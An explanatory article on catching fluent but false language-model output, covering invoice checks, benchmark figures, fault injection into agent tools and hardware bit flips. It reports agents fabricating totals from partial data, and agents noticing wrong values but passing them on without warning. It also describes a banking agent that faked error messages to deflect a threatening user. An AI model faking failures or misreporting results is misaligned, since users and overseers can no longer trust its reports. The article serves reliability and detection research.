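# Detecting corrupted or false language-model output when the text is fluent

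## What format checks catch and what readable text hides

Companies use large language models, programs that produce text in response to text, to read invoices, fill databases, answer customers and write code. With older software, engineers learned to catch much of the bad data by its form, such as a missing field, a letter where a number belongs, or a file that will not open. A language model's mistakes usually appear in fluent output, meaning text that is grammatical, on topic and in the expected format, whether or not it is true. Anyone who wants to catch them therefore has to check what the text claims or where it came from.

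Take an invoice. A printer bills a company for 4,180 euros, made up of 3,800 euros of goods and 380 euros of tax. A model reads the bill and returns a record in JSON, a common text format that pairs each value with a field name:

`{"supplier": "Norden Print", "date": "2026-10-14", "total": 4810.00, "currency": "EUR"}`

Two digits have changed places. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong value in the right format with no sign of failure. AI agents notice explicit errors, such as a timeout or an error message, more readily. Before paying, the accounts software runs five ordinary checks. One uses a schema, a list of the fields a record must have.

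| Check | Rule | Result for 4,810 | What it would catch in a broken reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text must be readable as JSON | Passes | A reply that stops at `"total": 48` with no closing bracket |
| Schema | All four fields must be present | Passes | The same cut-off reply after repair software adds the bracket: it has no currency |
| Type | The total must be a number | Passes | A garbled `"48l0"`, with a letter among the digits |
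| Range | The total must lie between 0 and 20,000 | Passes | A stutter such as 48104810 |
| Past values | The total must lie within this supplier's usual 3,500 to 5,500 | Passes | A total of 48 |

Format checks catch malformed data, but tightening them would not help much with a plausible but wrong total. Any range that allows for normal variation in a supplier's totals will include both 4,180 and 4,810. A checksum, a short code that reveals later changes to a file, would also match if the software computed it after the model wrote the wrong total.

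Comparing the record with the original bill does catch the error. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a design for business document software that first searches the original document for the extracted value, then looks for it beside a label such as "Total:", since a number can appear on a page in some other role. The figure 4,810 appears nowhere on the printer's bill, so the search fails and the software flags it. The software then tests whether the line items sum to the subtotal and whether the tax and total reconcile. This would also catch the error, because 3,800 plus 380 is not 4,810, but the test requires the net amount and the tax, and the four-field record above includes neither.

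### Why the text runs on smoothly after a wrong word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, a study of invoices and receipts, write the step like this:

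P(tᵢ | t₍<ᵢ₎, S, I, x)

Here tᵢ is the next token, t₍<ᵢ₎ is everything the model has written so far, S is the schema, I is the set of instructions and x is the document. Software then either picks the most probable token or samples, drawing one at random so that more probable tokens come up more often. It adds the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats.

Suppose the model has written `"total": 4` and gives "180" a probability of 0.95 and "810" a probability of 0.03. (The numbers are invented, and real models split figures into tokens in various ways.) Sampling will produce 4810 instead of 4180 about 3% of the time. Always taking the most probable token prevents this error, but it doesn't help when a blurred scan leads the model to rate "810" highest.

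Either way, the wrong digits are now part of t₍<ᵢ₎, and nothing in the formula records whether an earlier token was right. The ending ".00" is about as likely after 4810 as after 4180. If the model then writes a cover note, the most likely note matches the record and gives the amount due as 4,810 euros. A model can correct itself later, but only where a correction is a likely continuation. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, cite earlier research in which models "snowball" a false premise, elaborating on it so that the text stays coherent. They also decline to define hallucination by surface plausibility, because current models are "fluent by default" and nearly every output would qualify. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, has the same problem, since both totals may be ordinary.

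### What structured output removes

A malformed reply at least stops the process, but model providers have made such replies rare with structured output, which forces the model's text into a given schema. tianpan.co's *The Schema Problem*, an engineer's guide to the technique, dates OpenAI's strict version to August 2024 and notes that Anthropic followed with a similar one. At each step, software rules out every token the schema doesn't allow next and picks from the rest. If the schema requires a number after `"total":`, it accepts both "180" and "810" but not a remark that the scan is too blurred to read. A model that might have written that remark must now supply a figure. Designers can give the model an alternative by allowing an empty value, as Hemmer and colleagues did for fields missing from the document.

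A reply can satisfy a required format and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in their replies with a checked answer. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its replies had every value right. GLM-4.7 had the highest accuracy on individual values, at 83.0%. In one error, a meeting transcript gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, and a model returned 25 to 35.

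Singh and colleagues also ran three models on 115 meeting transcripts with and without schema enforcement. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 86% to 96% and the share of correct values from 23.7% to 27.0%. Because the scoring gives zero to any reply that fails the format check, having more valid replies can raise the share of correct values even if the valid replies are no more accurate. Dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid replies gives a rough accuracy for the valid replies alone, which was 28% both with and without enforcement. The same calculation gives 25% and 24% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 21% both times for GPT-5.4. For the two Gemini models, enforcement therefore let about ten more replies in a hundred pass the format check, but most of the values in those replies were probably wrong.

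These error levels are somewhat high for a careful present-day system, because Singh and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could, counted "USA" as wrong where the answer was "United States", and tested models that newer ones have since overtaken. Their company's own model is also among the 21 tested. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, has newer figures from 1,500 private documents, including invoices and receipts, with 15 questions on each. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 99% of the questions correctly and got every answer right on 92% of the documents. Drex Max v1.1, a cheaper specialized model, answered 97% correctly but got only 63% of documents fully right. That drop is expected if errors are independent, since 0.97 multiplied by itself 15 times is about 0.63. For a company that makes payments from whole records, the share of documents fully right matters more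 than the share of questions answered correctly.

### Four sources of bad output

So far the model has made the mistake unaided, but the same wrong total could reach the accounts software in four ways.

A fluent reply can give the wrong total for a bill because of four kinds of problem. The first is hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model produces without anyone interfering, as when the bill reads 4,180 and the model writes 4,810. The second is corruption, an accidental change caused by faulty hardware, software or data. A defective chip might alter a number partway through the calculation and make the model choose "810" instead of "180". The third is tampering with the reply. The model answers correctly, but someone changes the total at a relay, a service that passes messages between the user's software and the model provider. The fourth is false material in what the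 model read. A fraudster changes the bill before it arrives, or a clerk mistypes it, and the model correctly copies 4,810.

The accounts software receives the same record each time. What differs is which further check will help:

| Source of the wrong total | Ask the model again | Compare with the bill | Verify a signature from the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Catches a chance slip, misses a steady misreading | Catches | Misses |
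| Corruption inside the model's calculation | Catches an intermittent fault, may miss a lasting one | Catches | Misses |
| Tampering with the reply | Misses if the relay makes the same change each time | Catches | Catches |
| False material in the bill | Misses | Misses | Misses |

A valid signature shows that the provider sent the reply in this form, but the provider's system will sign a wrong number as readily as a right one. Comparing the reply with the bill works well here, but only if the bill is correct. Only an outside record, such as the purchase order, could expose a false bill. For many questions put to a model, there is no bill to compare against, and the choice of check depends heavily on which source of error seems most likely.

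No single check works for every hallucination. Kim and colleagues distinguish semantic illusions, which some rewording of the question corrects, from confabulations, for which no rewording they tried produced the right answer. Asking again has a fair chance of correcting a semantic illusion, but with a confabulation the answer may be wrong every time.

### How often leading models guess

Hallucination is the source with the best current figures. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software, and a model may decline to answer. The firm publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

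wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is calculated only over the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and it measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

The leading models differ widely on that measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported even higher rates for OpenAI's newer models, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

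Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 50% is the share of false answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among everything it writes. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to 11% of the other 42%, or a little under 5% of all questions. The firm's net score of 48 allows a rough estimate for Claude Opus 5.5. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, which fits the figures for both Gemini models, then Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65% of the questions right and about 17% wrong. By that estimate, it gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also over three times as many false ones.

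These percentages don't carry over directly to everyday use. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test in October, it removed questions that models had come to answer too easily, so the remaining questions are deliberately hard. The test also measures recall, which is a different task from reading a total off a bill. In everyday use, too, some models often decline when they lack an answer, while others usually produce one.

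### Measuring a check

Two rates describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of bad outputs that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it flags. Hemmer and colleagues' results supply real counts. They trained a small model, Ministral-8B, to extract data from shop receipts, and passed its output through three checks: the format is valid, every value appears in the receipt's text, and the sums agree to within 0.5%. Their percentages work out as follows for every 100 receipts:

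| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one field wrong | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Every field right | 3 | 71 | 74 |

The checks caught 12 of the 26 bad records (46%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 74 good ones (4%). The arithmetic check caught all 12. The format check and the search of the receipt's text flagged none of the 26 bad records, although the text search flagged 39 in every 100 records on a second, harder set of receipts.

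Even among records that a person had corrected by hand, 3.5% failed the arithmetic check. Most of these false alarms occurred because software confused commas with decimal points. Others occurred because a discount did not fit the schema, a photograph had cut off a figure, or the shop had added up wrongly. A bad record can also pass the check when the model extracts only a few fields, because the software infers the other fields from those and the sums then agree automatically.

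Many detectors return a score instead of a yes or no, and the user sets the threshold for flagging an output. A lower threshold catches more bad outputs but also causes more false alarms. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number, the chance that the detector scores a random bad item above a random good one, with a tie counting as half. If two bad replies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bad reply scores higher in five of the six possible bad-good pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The receipt checks, treated as a score of one or zero, have an AUROC of 0.71.

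All three measures depend on what the tester counts as bad. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, and found that the detectors flagged replies that expressed doubt more often than confident false ones. A test that counts expressed doubt as hallucination will therefore overstate how useful a detector is, because it credits the detector for flagging replies that readers could already see were uncertain.

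## How often AI agents notice an explicit error and a plausible wrong value

The most direct way to learn how many wrong values a system catches is to plant some and count. Engineers call this fault injection, and they used it on computers and live web services long before language models. A company whose software reads invoices could swap two digits in a few hundred totals, run all the records through its usual process and see which ones it flags. The altered records give a detection rate and the untouched ones a false alarm rate. It makes sense to run this test before buying or building a detector, because it shows which errors the system already stops.

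Most published tests of this kind involve AI agents, which are language models that call tools such as a search engine, a database or a calculator and act on the results. The tester adds software that intercepts a tool's result and changes it to a wrong value in the usual format before the agent receives it. These tests measure how well a language model catches errors that come from outside it. They matter to anyone who relies on an agent to stop bad data, but they are only indirect evidence about a model's own mistakes.

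In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 short arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. The models often copied the wrong figure and wrote a justification for it, and their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than with no calculator.

### Error messages and wrong values compared

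Kraishan (2026) compared explicit and silent errors in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as file systems, travel bookings and trading accounts. The models formed three pairs, one from each of three families (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3). Each pair had a standard model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers.

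In each trial, the software either left the tools alone or introduced one of four faults, once. A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter (an input that the tool no longer accepts under its old name) all produced an error message. The fourth fault, silent corruption, let the call succeed but changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analyzed 1,694, excluding 226 in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent never called the affected tool. A separate model, which was not told which trials had a fault, classified the agent's next message by whether it treated the result as a problem. Its classifications matched a person's in 86% of a sample.

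| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem | Margin over no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% | |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 32.0 points |
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 64.5 points |

Agents noticed the three explicit faults at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although one calls for a retry, another for a new plan and another for a rewritten request. Each fault produces an error message, so the agent only has to read it. To catch a wrong value, the agent has to compare it with something else, such as a fuel level with the size of the tank.

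A false alarm rate of 26.8% looks very high. Kraishan attributes it to real errors that the simulated environments produce, such as failed log-ins and insufficient balances. The rate excludes trials in which the examined call itself returned such an error, which agents correctly remarked on 90% of the time. The false alarms that were counted probably include comments on problems from earlier in the task and some misjudgments by the scoring model.

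The baseline matters because an agent that often reports problems will sometimes report one in a faulty trial by coincidence. If these coincidental reports are as common in faulty trials as in fault-free ones, 73.2 of every 100 faulty trials would have had no report without the fault. Silent errors prompted a report in 32.0 of those 73.2 trials, or 44%. The corresponding figure for explicit errors is 88%. Treated as a yes-or-no detector, the agent has an AUROC of 0.66 for silent errors and 0.82 for explicit ones.

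Kraishan also checked whether the files, bookings and accounts ended up as they would have without the fault. Two fault-free runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time, and runs with a silent error agreed with fault-free runs 60.4% of the time. The difference was small because the faults altered only what the agent read, not the underlying records. An agent could make the right booking but tell the user the wrong price. A company that tests only whether its agents complete their tasks could miss this kind of error.

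### How often the wrong value reaches the final answer

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the adoption rate, the share of cases in which an agent's final answer to the user repeats false content planted in a tool's output. They tested 14 models with three tools. For web search, they used software to rewrite the results for 418 factual questions so that the results supported a wrong answer. For a code executor, which runs short programs, the software scaled every number in the output up or down and sometimes reversed its sign. The third tool was a sub-agent, a second language model that summarizes documents for the first, and they planted a false claim in its summary.

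| Tool | Adoption of the most plausible errors | Adoption of other errors | Override rate, most plausible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 36.9% for invented values, 12.6% for unrelated ones | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 27.3% for a false claim added to the true ones | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 24.5% for errors of more than 100% | 33.5% |

In web search, the most plausible errors were real values that had once been right or that people easily confuse with the right one, such as naming Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. The invented name "Teslan Fengrave" would be a less plausible error, and "11", the answer to some other question, would be an unrelated one. Agents adopted invented values about three times as often as unrelated ones, perhaps because a made-up name is at least the right kind of answer.

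Agents adopted 35.5% of the code executor's wrong values on average. They adopted 56.3% when the altered number kept its sign, but only 14.7% when its sign was flipped. They also adopted 13.0% of wrong results for additions and 57.1% for logarithms, which are much harder to estimate without a tool.

Adoption is not always a mistake, since search engines are meant to supply facts that the model lacks. Yang and colleagues therefore also report an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results. The override rate was similar for facts that never change (53.9%) and facts that change fast (56.1%), so a reasonable preference for fresh search results over memory when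 facts change does not explain much of it.

Stronger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of the plausible errors, and their override rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%. These estimates are rough because there were so few questions. The interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the 14 models in the main test, had lower rates than any of the four.

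The instructions may explain part of the code executor's result. Six of the models adopted a wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, but only 1.8% of the time when the same number came from a user's message. In the tool version, the prompt told the agent to use the executor, so the agent may have reported the tool's number even when it could work out the right one.

### Noticing an error without correcting it

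Some agents passed on a wrong value after writing that it looked wrong. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning text of two Qwen3 models in runs where the final answer repeated the code executor's wrong number. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, and it included the correct number in 73% and 64%. Those shares somewhat overstate how often the models doubted the number, because the count includes remarks about rounding and formatting. The smaller model never warned users, and the larger one warned them in 7% of the runs. Across all 14 models and both search and code, 4.2% of the final answers that repeated planted content carried a warning. Without Muse Glimmer, which warned users unusually often, the figure was 1.5%.

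Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, traced the steps from noticing an error to correcting it. They took 167 points in real e-commerce workflows and made three versions of each, one with a correct value, one with a silent error and one with an explicit error. In one silent error, the profile tool returns "blockchain" instead of "local sports" as the interest of a user who mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain. Each of ten models received the same record of the work so far and continued from there. Every error was recoverable because calling the tool again would return the correct value.

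The models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks with the correct value, 51% to 56% with explicit errors, and 28% to 40% with silent errors. Even Claude Opus 4.8, which did best with silent errors, completed nearly 50% fewer tasks with them than with the correct value.

The models noticed between 21% and 34% of the silent errors and between 47% and 59% of the explicit ones. These figures are far below Kraishan's because Zhang and colleagues required an agent to identify the problem and take some step to fix it, while Kraishan counted a remark as enough. The agents also started from a record that already contained the error, which may make a value look settled.

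Noticing a silent error helped mainly when the agent called the original tool again. Among runs that noticed one, 66% succeeded with a new call and 39% without. But only 87 of the 147 runs that made a new call obtained the correct value. The other 60 obtained a value that matched neither the correct one nor the planted one. Some agents corrected the error but later lost the correction. One recovered the right timestamps and used them in its next step, but later redefined the period it was looking at and chose the wrong comment.

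Agents did worst when a silent error replaced a category with a broader or narrower one. They noticed the error 10% of the time and completed 14% of the tasks. They noticed wrong numbers 34% of the time but still completed only 22% of the tasks. An agent can check a number directly against the source, but it can recognize a wrong category such as "blockchain" only by considering what else the user watches.

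### Partial results and invented errors

A tool can also return too little. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four models through 30 tasks with working files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. They sorted the final answers into correct answers, honest failures (the agent reported that it could not get the data or gave no result) and fabrications (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact). Across 2,100 runs with a fault, the fabrication rate ranged from 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

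The kind of fault affected the outcome more than the model did. When the system denied permission to open a file, 78% of runs ended in honest failure and 15% in fabrication. When the tool returned only part of the data, 38% ended in fabrication. One agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported the total revenue as $32,000, when the full table came to $48,750. The fabrication rate when data is actually missing is probably higher than 38%, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault there was nothing to cut.

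Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the timing of the fault the same and varied only what the tool returned. The fabrication rate was 35% with partial data, 20% with an empty result and 16% with a clear refusal. They also had a stronger model watch the agents, helped by code that searched the tool results for the figures in the answer. This cut fabrication from 17% to 11% overall, but only from 38% to 32% for partial data, because a total computed from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

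Error messages are easier for agents to handle, but a model can write a false one. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a banking agent built on GPT-4o. During an early trial, a user threatened that the agent's connection would "die", and the agent replied three times with what looked like a Python error message. It then carried on normally when the user offered a password. The researchers report that no such error had occurred. The messages contain memory addresses with the letter w, but real addresses use only digits and the letters a to f.

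In later experiments, the agent had to follow conflicting rules. For instance, it had to help with billing but could not open the billing records or step out of its role. The agent invented no failures in 360 turns of conversation when the rules still allowed some honest reply, but it invented them in six of eight long sessions when the rules excluded every honest reply. In one of those sessions, it blamed a slow hand-off to a billing module that appeared nowhere in its instructions.

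How often this happens in ordinary use is unknown. The experiments used one older model, with a second model playing an increasingly frustrated customer. The instructions grew in stages and included permission to give plausible explanations. In the harshest setting, the prompt also contained fragments of error messages, which the agent completed. Even so, an error message in a model's reply does not prove that anything failed. The software's record of tool calls is better evidence because the model does not write it.

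### Why the same remedy helps in one test and fails in another

The obvious remedy for silent errors is to tell the agent to look out for them. Five of the tests tried this in some form:

| Test | Instruction to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The calculator can be wrong, so verify its output | Accuracy rose from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5 and from 86% to 89% for GPT-4 |
| Kraishan | Briefly check each result against what you expected | Agents noticed 60.6% of silent errors without the instruction and 59.6% with it |
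| Yang and colleagues | Verify conflicting results with further tool calls | Adoption fell from 75% to 70% in web search and from 40% to 30% with the code executor |
| Zhang and colleagues | Before using a result, consider whether it needs verifying | All three models tested noticed more errors, but task success rose little, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Report missing data and never invent a value | Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after denied permission but went from 38% to 40% with partial data |

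The instruction seems to work best when the model can settle the question itself. Sun and colleagues' models had to judge a single number and could redo the sum. Yang and colleagues also saw a clear improvement with arithmetic. In their web search test, the software also rewrote the results of new searches, so an agent that searched again usually got the same wrong answer. Kaynar and colleagues' instruction did not help with partial data, because an agent that adds up half a table has not knowingly invented anything. Kraishan's null result suggests that a general reminder loses its effect when the agent has to continue with a longer task, but it comes from a single pair of models.

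Yang and colleagues also tried instructing agents to compare each result with what they already knew. This reduced adoption in web search further, to 68%, but when the search results were correct, accuracy fell from 94% to 91%.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested whether a check works better than rerunning the task. In their benchmark, ToxicBench, agents answer questions about small data tables. The benchmark alters the result of the agent's analysis, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store, but leaves the table intact. Across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks, these alterations lowered a GPT model's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, from above 90% to between 59% and 67%.

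They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same tasks and compared several ways of using a second run. A single run succeeded 89% of the time. A second run with no knowledge of the first reached 100%. A second run with instructions to verify the first answer reached 90%, or 97% when it also had a long checklist.

The plain rerun did so well because the software altered only the first result, so the tool returned correct values on the second run regardless of the prompt. A smaller experiment by Tao and Yin confirmed that this mattered. With clean data, a fresh attempt gave 48 right answers out of 48, and a review of the earlier attempt gave 47. With corrupted data, neither method gave any right answers. The automatic scoring may also have lowered the verification prompt's score of 90%. On a sample of 20 tasks, the scorer gave that method 80%, but people who read the same answers gave it 100%, the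 same as the plain rerun.

When the software could also alter later results, Tao and Yin found 101 runs in which the agent checked its answer and still gave the planted one. In 78 of them, every relevant check had returned altered data. A second attempt is therefore a good way to handle a passing fault, but a persistent fault requires a different source of evidence. Making a second attempt about doubles the average running time, from 17 seconds to 36.

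The results also seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. In Kraishan's tests, reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than standard models from the same families. But Yang and colleagues found that reasoning made both sizes of Qwen3 they tested less likely to adopt plausible errors with all three tools. In web search, the larger model's adoption rate fell from 76% to 58%. When Kaynar and colleagues removed step-by-step reasoning from their agents, fabrication rose from 17% to 26%.

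These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests counted different things. Kraishan scored what the agent said after the faulty result, so an agent that noticed the error while reasoning but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. The other two tests scored final answers. Reasoning therefore probably prevents some wrong answers without making the agent more likely to report that a tool has failed.

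### When the wrong claim comes from another model

In nearly all of these experiments, the altered value came from a search engine, a database or a program. Yang and colleagues' sub-agent test is the closest to a person deciding whether to believe text from a language model. The main agent asked for summaries of papers and novels and received five sentences on each from another model, without the original text. The summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current language models, contained a planted false claim that this design relies on convolution, an older technique, instead of attention.

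Agents repeated the false claim in 24% of cases for well-known papers published before their training ended, and in 55% for papers published afterward. Knowing the subject seems to help agents somewhat in avoiding false claims. An agent that reviews a summary of a company's private contracts would have no such knowledge, so the higher figure is probably the better guide.

A harder version used multiple-choice questions about long texts. The sub-agent's report was eight or ten sentences long, and the researchers changed the one that decided the answer. Seven models adopted the wrong answer 94.7% of the time. With an accurate report, they answered 99.2% of the questions correctly. The override rate was 91.9%, but it is less informative here because each question had only four options, so some of the earlier correct answers must have been lucky guesses. The agents could not open the texts themselves,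 and asking for the report again would have returned the same sentences.

### Planting errors in one's own system

Published detection rates depend on the tasks and errors researchers chose, and newer models have surpassed most of the models they tested. A company that relies on an agent needs to measure how often that agent notices errors. To test whether errors in a model's output are noticed, the tester should alter the output just before the next person or program reads it.

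Each planted error should be large enough to change the outcome. Zhang and colleagues judged that 21 of their 167 errors were not. In one, an average viewing time of 64 seconds became 77, but both values exceeded the threshold of 60. The tester should also confirm that each error reached the run, since Tao and Yin's alterations reached only 74% to 86% of the runs in their main test. The test should include some errors that disappear on a second attempt and some that persist, because a system that reruns its tasks may catch all the errors that disappear but none that persist.

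In Kraishan's 374 trials with a silent error, the detection rate was 58.8%. If the trials had been independent, the margin would have been about 5 points either way. The actual interval runs from 45.7% to 71.2% because the trials reuse the same 24 tasks, and about 57 independent trials would have given the same precision. Testing one error in each of 300 different invoices will therefore be more informative than testing 30 errors in each of ten.

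## Hardware and serving faults that leave the text readable

The planted errors discussed so far came from tools, but a fault can also begin inside the computer that runs the model. A language model turns text into numbers and uses billions of numbers to compute each token. A stray particle, a worn chip or a software bug can change one of these numbers without stopping the program, and the model usually still returns fluent output. The effect on the reply depends largely on which part of the number changes.

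### How one flipped bit changes a number

Many models store their numbers in bfloat16, a format of 16 bits, each a 0 or a 1. Bit 15 gives the sign. Bits 14 to 7 hold the exponent E, which sets the number's size, and bits 6 to 0 hold the mantissa M, which sets its digits:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128)

For 0.75, the sign bit is 0, E is 126 and M is 64, which gives 2⁻¹ × 1.5. A fault that flips a single bit can have very different effects:

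| Flipped bit | Sign, exponent, mantissa | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | `0 01111110 1000000` | 0.75 |
| 0 (lowest in the mantissa) | `0 01111110 1000001` | 0.7539 |
| 3 (middle of the mantissa) | `0 01111110 1001000` | 0.78125 |
| 15 (sign) | `1 01111110 1000000` | −0.75 |
| 14 (highest in the exponent) | `0 11111110 1000000` | about 2.55 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping bit 0 raises M from 64 to 65 and the value by about half a percent. Flipping bit 14 raises E from 126 to 254, which multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸. If the original number lies between 1 and 2, flipping bit 14 raises E to 255, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number". "Not a number" is an error value that spreads to every result computed from it.

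### From a changed number to a changed reply

In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) tested how bit flips affect generated text. A model caches intermediate results for each token in a prompt so it doesn't have to recompute them. Many requests to a company's chatbot begin with the same instructions, and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, keeps one shared copy of the results for those instructions. A flipped bit in that copy can affect every request that uses it.

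In each trial, the model Qwen3-8B answered between 2 and 32 requests. The researchers then flipped one bit of a random number in the shared cache and ran the same requests again. The model always took the most probable token, so any difference came from the flip. In 60 trials without a flip, every reply matched exactly. They ran 150 trials for each of the 16 bits, 2,400 in all:

| Flipped bit | Trials | No reply changed | Replies changed without general collapse | Collapse |
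|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantissa (0–6) | 1,050 | 213 | 837 | 0 |
| Lower exponent (7–11) | 750 | 74 | 675 | 1 |
| Upper exponent (12–13) | 300 | 22 | 230 | 48 |
| Highest exponent (14) | 150 | 0 | 23 | 127 |
| Sign (15) | 150 | 16 | 134 | 0 |

A trial counted as a collapse if every reply changed and the new replies had almost nothing in common with the old ones. These new replies were mostly repeated fragments, which a simple check for repetition or high perplexity would catch. At 13 of the 16 bit positions, fewer than 1% of trials collapsed, and the altered replies were generally grammatical and on topic. The table may slightly understate how often text broke down, because a trial in which some replies turned to gibberish and others stayed the same would not count as a collapse.

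The number format probably explains why a few flips did little damage at bit 14 but a lot at bits 12 and 13. In a number of 2 or more, bit 14 is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the number to nearly zero. Bits 12 and 13 are usually 0 in such a number, and flipping them multiplies it by 2³² and 2⁶⁴ respectively. If about one in six cached numbers were 2 or more, this would account for the 23 trials at bit 14 without a collapse and the 24 collapses at each of the other two positions.

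In one trial with a flip at bit 3, the original reply suggested labeling a drawing of an atom with a name such as "Hydrogen" or "Helium". After the flip, the examples were "Hydrogen" and "Oxygen". Both versions are correct. Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how far replies moved from the originals but did not score accuracy, so their results don't show how many altered replies were wrong. The same kind of flip could presumably change an invoice total, and the reply would look just as normal.

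A further test with two models showed that the damage also lasted. The researchers flipped one bit and sent 100 more requests through the same cache, and the share of altered replies stayed roughly constant, at about 32% for the lowest mantissa bit on Qwen3-8B. Requests with a different opening were unaffected in all 120 trials that checked them. A company that monitors only average quality could therefore miss a fault that affects one customer's instructions.

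None of this shows how often such flips occur. Yamamoto and Matsuura assumed an attacker who could flip any chosen bit, and nobody has demonstrated such an attack against this kind of shared cache. vLLM's maintainers declined their proposed fix because they considered the attack implausible. Accidental flips would have the same effect. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits where operators switch it on, but it does not protect the circuits that do the arithmetic.

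### Changed text and changed answers

In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) measured changes in a medical model's wording separately from changes in its answers. They gave the model, OpenBioLLM, 60 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and it answered 43 correctly. They then repeated those 43 questions with a flipped bit in one of the 32-bit integers that hold running sums of products during the calculation. They ran two trials per question for each group of eight bits, or 86 trials per group.

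Flips in bits 0 to 23 did not change any of the text, including the answer. Flips in bits 24 to 31 changed the text in 73 of 86 trials (84.9%) but made the answer wrong in only 5 (5.8%). With so few trials, the 95% interval for the rate of wrong answers is 2.5% to 12.9%. The test started only from correct answers, so it could not measure how often a flip corrects a wrong one.

The answer letter comes early in the reply, before a small change can grow. In a longer clinical summary, the important facts would come later, so 5.8% could be a large underestimate. Nobody checked whether the rewritten explanations were medically correct.

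Flipping the low bits did no harm in the medical test, although flipping even the lowest bit in Yamamoto and Matsuura's cache altered about 20% of replies. Two differences probably account for this. Their model reads a cached number again for every new token, while the medical test disturbed a single sum. The medical model also rescales its sums after adding them, which removes small errors.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured how the timing of a fault affects accuracy. They ran three models on 13 tasks and flipped one bit per run, either in an intermediate result or in a weight, one of the numbers a model learns in training. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 on tasks that require longer answers, such as writing code. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, faults in the calculation of the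 first token lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 79.5%. Faults in later tokens didn't lower it, because the first token already gave the answer.

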